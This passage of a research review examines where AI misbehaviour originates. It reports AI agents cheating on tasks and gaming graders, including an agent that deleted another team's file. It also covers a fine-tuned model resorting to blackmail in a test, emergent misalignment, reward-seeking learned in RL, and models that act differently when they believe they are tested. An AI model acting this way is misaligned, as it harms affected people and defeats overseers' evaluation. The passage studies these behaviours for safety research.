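If models drift back toward their pretraining behavior, cleaner pretraining data should make the drift less dangerous. Ji and colleagues expect cleaning to help but consider it too expensive for the benefit. But in Maini and colleagues' experiment, filtering alone didn't make refusals last longer.

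Drift also requires further training, so it does not show that a model with fixed parameters must misbehave at some minimum rate. It is still a serious problem for open-weight models and for companies that fine-tune a model on their own data.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a small amount of bad data can also lead to bad behavior on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. Unlike a jailbroken model, whose refusals a user has bypassed, such a model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

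Later experiments produced the effect by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Some experiments needed only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of the add-on fine-tuning described in the previous section. Such a small change could hardly teach a model a wide range of new behavior, so the model had probably learned most of it already.

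One explanation is that the model learned many characters from its pretraining data, and the bad examples make it act like one of the unpleasant ones. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to features inside the network that correspond to such characters. On this view, a doctor who gives reckless advice is more likely to be careless or malicious than to be a good person with one odd habit, so a model trained on such advice also behaves badly in other situations.

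*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that pretraining affects which questions bring out bad answers. After narrow fine-tuning, the model's answers were more misaligned on some test questions than on others, and the pretrained model's internal activity on a question helped predict how misaligned the answer would be. This doesn't show that the model learned a villainous character from a particular kind of text, since some questions may leave more room for a bad answer. The researchers also varied the training schedule, but found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well with less damage to the model's broader behavior.

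Some traits come from more recent sources. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Unlike the comparison models, it was confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test. Both traits seem to have come mainly from the teacher model that wrote its training answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with another teacher's removed the traits, but leaving the prompts out did not. Presumably, the rest of the data still carried the first teacher's habits, while the new answers gave the model better examples to copy.

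Anthropic attributes the blackmail by an earlier Claude mostly to pretraining, so the same behavior may have different immediate causes in different models. Gemini's teacher model may also have learned the behavior from its own pretraining data.

### Cheating rates in finished systems

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's safety tests, shows large differences in how often AI models misbehave. These differences suggest that pretraining data doesn't fix the rate of bad behavior, because models trained on broadly similar web text should otherwise misbehave about equally often. One of the tests measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. In 25 scenarios, AI agents do ordinary work and have opportunities to cheat. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free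 up space in shared storage and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
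| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

The cause of the gap is unknown because these developers don't publish their training corpora, and their models also differ in size, ability and post-training. But Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% even though they probably share much of their web text, so post-training seems a likelier explanation than the amount of harmful text. Cheating on a task is only a loose proxy for violence or fraud, but the results are at least evidence against a high minimum rate of cheating in every model trained on web text.

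There is also direct evidence that post-training can improve behavior beyond the situations it covers. OpenAI reported this for reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment on an open model with 20 billion parameters, using 100 training steps of 512 responses each. The model improved in subjects the training had left out and became harder to push into a malicious role. Results on two newer models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for these models, which also had less room to improve.

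A low rate in one test may not hold in other situations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

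These results fit the earlier argument that post-training can make a behavior rare overall while leaving it common in the contexts that favor it. They also weaken one reassurance about Wolf and colleagues' theorem, that ordinary users may never write the kind of prompt that brings out bad behavior. In a team of agents, one agent's mistake can create a harmful context for all the others, even without an attacker.

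### Dangerous behavior learned from rewards

Reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earns a high score more common, even if it doesn't resemble human text or the model's developers never intended it. A program called a grader usually assigns the score, so a model can learn to aim for a high score instead of doing the task as intended, which is called reward-seeking.

It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two as follows:

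1. They make two copies of a model.
2. They train one copy on invented documents that describe a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents describe the opposite preferences.
3. They give both copies a coding task that they can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compare how often each copy breaks the promise. A large gap means that beliefs about the grader strongly affect the model's behavior.

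They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions had the same pretraining, so that data can't explain why the gap grew, though it may have supplied the idea of a grader. In 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

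The percentages don't apply to the o3 that people used, because these versions had no safety training. The invented documents also seem to have made the models more honest in general. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Comparing the two copies mostly removes this effect, but the effect still makes the individual rates hard to interpret.

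The finding may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. OpenAI's training run may have differed in ways that matter, such as its length or the kinds of tasks.

### How rewards spread a trait

To explain why such traits spread, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In a simple case, where each round of training changes the probability of every answer in proportion to its reward, the equation becomes

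change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to get higher rewards, even if the developer doesn't reward the trait itself. In the paper's toy model, the reward depended on a hidden measure of quality. Traits that were merely correlated with quality became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

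Suppose 10% of a model's answers are aimed at the grader, and these earn a reward 60% of the time, while the others earn one 50% of the time. The covariance between aiming at the grader and earning a reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.009, and the average reward is 0.51, so the share of answers aimed at the grader rises by about 1.8 points in the first round. Each further round multiplies the odds of such an answer by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.

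| Rounds of training | Starting share 10% | Starting share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 81% | 3.7% |
| 40 | 99% | 60% |
| 60 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Cutting the starting share a hundredfold delays the rise by about 26 rounds but doesn't prevent it. So rewards that favor a trait could still make it common even if filtering had made it rarer in the base model.

Rewards can also make a trait less common. If the answers aimed at the grader succeeded only 40% of the time, 60 rounds would cut their share from 10% to about one in 6 million. The formula sets no minimum, but real training uses a limited number of sampled answers. Samyani and Jozdien's run used 51,200, and a behavior this rare would probably not appear in any of them, so training could not penalize it.

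Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, since almost every environment has a grader.

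### Why a floor would be only part of the total

Suppose a system misbehaves in 0.01% of its actions because of what it learned from harmful text, and in 0.8% because of what it learned from rewards. If the two causes are independent, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.008) ≈ 0.81%

Removing every harmful page from the pretraining data would lower the total rate only to 0.8%. Harmless demonstrations can also add to this rate, as in the example of the pharmacist whose messages leave out the patient's file. Because rewards can amplify a tendency that began in pretraining, we can't tell from the total how much of it is inherited.

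### What a measured zero means

A test with no incidents doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a system misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

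| Runs without an incident | Upper limit on the rate | Incidents this allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% | 24,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

The limit is looser if the runs are not independent. Gray Swan's test repeats each variant of its scenarios five times, for a total of at least 125 runs. If an agent always behaved the same way in all five repeats, 125 runs would provide only as much information as 25, and a perfect score would be compatible with a rate of about 11%.

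Missed incidents also weaken the limit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and it describes the results as lower-bound estimates because this monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches a fraction r of all incidents, the limit becomes 3/(r × n), so it doubles when the monitor catches half of them.

The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognize a test and choose the answer they expect the evaluators to want. Such a model could score perfectly over any number of runs and still misbehave when it believes nobody is grading it.
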